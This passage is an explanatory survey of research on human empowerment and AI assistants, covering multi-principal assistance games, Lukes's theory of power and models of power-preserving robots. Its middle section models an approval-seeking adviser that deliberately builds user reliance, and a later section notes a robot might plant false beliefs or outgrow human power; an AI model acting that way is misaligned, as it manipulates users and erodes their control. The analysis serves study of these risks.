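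We can measure how much this learning adds to the human's power by averaging over all values of θ, treating each as equally likely. A human working alone gets 1.5 on average. The average rises to 51.5 with a robot that learns nothing and always makes 50 of each, and to about 69.3 with a robot that learns from the human's best demonstration.

The robot's resources add to the human's power because the two have exactly the same goal. For the same reason, the agents' POWER rose and fell together in the grid experiments with identical goals. If the robot belonged to a paperclip company and shared its goal instead, knowing what the human wants might help the robot sell paperclips to the human at a higher price.

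### When several people share a helper

A helper with several users first needs a way to weigh their interests. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, mention two ways, maximising the sum of everyone's payoffs or maximising the lowest payoff. Suppose one plan gives Anne 10 and Bill 1, while another gives them 5 each. Maximising the sum favours the first plan, which totals 11 rather than 10, while maximising the lowest payoff favours the second.

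Sharing a helper also gives people a reason to mislead it. Suppose the helper copies the average of the mixes that Anne and Bill demonstrate. Anne wants 60 per cent paperclips and Bill wants 20 per cent. If both are honest, the helper makes 40 per cent paperclips. But if Bill is honest, Anne can get exactly what she wants by demonstrating 100 per cent. Bill's best reply is to demonstrate 0 per cent, which brings the result to 50 per cent. Neither can then do better by changing only their own demonstration. Compared with the honest result, Anne gains and Bill loses, because Bill had less room to exaggerate.

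*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that a computer can quickly find the misleading demonstration that works best against one widely used kind of learning method. As a real example of people using extreme inputs, the paper cites the pranksters who in 2016 took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to mix racist remarks into its conversation.

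Both papers apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Suppose people can have any preferences, and the helper's rule leaves nothing to chance. If each person has a best demonstration regardless of what the others do, the rule must either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose. Rules that use chance are limited in a similar way.

Restricting preferences can avoid this result. When the three directors in the earlier example settled on the middle of their ideal dividends, none could gain by exaggerating. This does not work for many jobs people might give a helper, because the options do not lie along a single line.

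Another solution, proposed in the second paper, is to learn from choices that also matter to the person making them. Suppose Anne values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Two other people vote, one for her second choice and one for her third. If Anne votes honestly for her first choice, the options tie, and a random draw gives her 1/3 on average. Voting for her second choice would guarantee her 0.4, so she has a reason to vote dishonestly.

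Now suppose that each person receives the option they vote for in addition to the joint result. An honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to Anne, while a dishonest one is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. In three-person votes of this kind, the share of possible preferences that give a voter some reason to mislead falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

An assistant can also reduce the power of people it does not serve. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. They prove more generally that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant often enough chooses actions that help its user and harm the bystander, and if these losses outweigh any gains to the bystander from the assistant's other actions.

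### Power that prevents grievances

An agent that can change what other people want may not need to bargain with or outvote them. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that winning open disagreements is only the most visible form of power. People can also use power to keep an issue off the agenda. The third dimension of power, as he called it, is shaping people's beliefs and desires so that they never develop a grievance. Lukes considered this the most effective form because it prevents conflict from arising.

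One of his examples came from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, adopted pollution controls in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel was dominant, waited until 1962. This fits the idea that a company has more power over a town when it has no rivals in the local industry. But the towns differed in other ways, including the strength of their party organisations. Residents of Gary may also have wanted cleaner air but kept quiet because they feared losing their jobs, in which case the company influenced what they did without changing what they wanted.

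Critics often object that Lukes needs a standard of people's real interests. If residents say they are content, an observer who claims that someone has power over them must know what they would otherwise want. Lukes answered that people's real interests are what they would choose for themselves if they were free from the other party's power. In the pollution case, he thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned. Other cases are harder, and an observer may attribute their own values to everyone else.

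In the umbrella market, whether advertising helps the buyer can depend on whether we judge by the buyer's old value or the new one. Suppose a single seller's advertising raises the buyer's value by 1/2, so that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1½. The seller does not know the exact value and does best by charging 3/4. Judged by the new value, the buyer gains about 0.28 on average, up from 1/8 before the advertising. Judged by the old value, the buyer loses about 0.09 on average, because the buyer often pays more than the umbrella used to be worth to them.

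If two sellers own one umbrella each, the price is still zero, and the buyer gains 1/2 on average even by the old value. Neither seller earns anything from the advertising, so neither has a reason to pay for it. How resources are divided among rivals can therefore affect both whether anyone tries to change what an agent wants and how much the agent loses if someone does.

We can sometimes show that an agent has shaped other people's wants without deciding what their real interests are. As with the investors who may or may not influence taxes, we imagine changing only what the agent wants and ask whether other people's wants would change too. If the people of Gary would have come to demand clean air had U.S. Steel favoured it, the company had power over their wants. To judge whether that power harmed them, we still need a standard for their real interests.

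### Losing control by taking advice

An adviser can gain influence over someone without changing what that person wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver still wants to go to the same places but can no longer find the way alone.

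In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice with probability ε in each round and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance on the adviser then changes as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how much the latest message increases it. Flattering messages might have a high η.

Oberman measures the person's power by how well they are guaranteed to do at each goal they might have, whatever the adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone, this guarantee never rises as the person relies more on the adviser. Oberman chose a worst-case measure because he follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are less free when someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it.

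A worst-case measure also doesn't depend on how influence is divided among advisers. If several advisers who can send the same messages share a total influence of ε, in the worst case they all give the most harmful advice, just as a single adviser with that influence might. In practice, advisers with different aims may contradict one another, and the person may do much better than the worst-case guarantee.

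Oberman then supposes that the adviser's reward is the approval it receives. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it earns less approval now, but people who rely on the adviser more rate it higher later. In his example, such a message lowers current approval by 0.1 and closes 1 per cent of the gap between present and complete reliance. Reliance does not fade, and each extra unit of it adds one unit of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round at 0.95 of the one before.

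If the person starts with no reliance, the first such message adds 0.01 of approval to every later round. These gains are worth about 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 the adviser gives up by sending the message, and about 0.102 in a 16-round session. The adviser therefore does best if it never builds reliance in the 15-round session but starts to build it in the 16-round session, even though its reward for each message is the same in both.

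In the example, the person would always choose a hard but worthwhile task if left alone, while the adviser's useful answer and its reliance-building message both recommend an easy, worthless one. With no limit on the session, the adviser does best by building reliance for 64 rounds and then stopping, when the person follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time. This lowers the value the person can guarantee from 1 per round to about 0.53. An adviser that values each round at 0.99 of the one before benefits from building reliance until ε is about 0.9.

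Given these results, checking how much the person relies on the adviser before they start using it does not limit how far that reliance will grow. A permanent cap on ε does limit how much of their guarantee the person can lose. Resetting the relationship often enough, for instance by erasing the adviser's memory, can remove the reason to build reliance. But neither a cap nor a reset undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

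The model leaves out people who use advice to make a plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from an unusual route that there is traffic ahead and finds another way round. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from observations of real users. The model also does not cover Lukes's third dimension of power, because Oberman leaves changes in people's wants to future work.

### Machines that try to preserve people's power

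In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a robot that tries to increase people's power without learning what they want. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are a person's chances of attaining each of their possible goals, the measure is:

*X* = *c*₁² + *c*₂² + …

power in bits = log₂ *X*

A sure choice between two goals gives an *X* of 2, which is one bit of power. Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable options. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, can get each result with a chance of 1/2. The squares of these chances add up to an *X* of 1, so the person's power is zero.

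This measure depends on how votes are divided among rivals. If any two shareholders are equally likely to agree or disagree, a holder of 30 votes gets its way half the time against one owner of 70 and three-quarters of the time against two owners of 35. Counting both of its possible goals, its *X* is 1/2 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so its power rises from −1 bit to about 0.17 bits.

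To compare situations that affect several people, the robot adds up 1/*X* for everyone and prefers a lower total. When three people hold 30, 70 and 0 votes, the total is 2 + 1/2 + 2 = 4.5. When they hold 30, 35 and 35, it is about 2.67. The robot would therefore prefer the more equal division, even though the person who had 70 votes loses some power.

Under the same rule, the fewer options someone has, the harder it is to make up for taking one away. Taking one option from someone with 100 requires giving at least two more to another person with 100, or five more to someone with 200. If Anne and Bill have two options each, nothing the robot could give Bill would make up for leaving Anne with only one, because Anne's 1/*X* would rise by 1/2 and Bill's could fall by at most that much.

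This protection is weaker when more people stand to gain. If Anne lost her last choice but Bill and Carol each went from two options to five, the total would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, and the robot would prefer the change. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham instead raise 1/*X* to a power ξ. Then, if at most 2^ξ − 1 other people gain and each starts with two options, their gains can never outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. When ξ is 2, no benefit to three such people would be enough.

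The later paper also derives this formula from a list of conditions. One is that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should count as an improvement, as long as it does not reverse their positions. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population should not change the total. People who reject these conditions can reject the formula, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of them may seem extreme.

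A robot with this objective would usually divide resources equally between two people. It would give everything to one person only if resources became so much more useful in large amounts that this produced a better total. The robot might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. And it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate.

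The evidence that such a robot would behave well is limited. In all five runs of the 2025 paper's only learning experiment, a simulated robot on a small grid fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way without being told where the human wanted to go. The experiment included only one human, so it could not test how the robot would divide power between people.

The measure covers a fixed range of possible goals, so the robot cannot raise people's scores simply by making them content with less. But their scores also would not fall if the robot changed what they wanted and left their options the same. Lukes thought this kind of power was the most effective.
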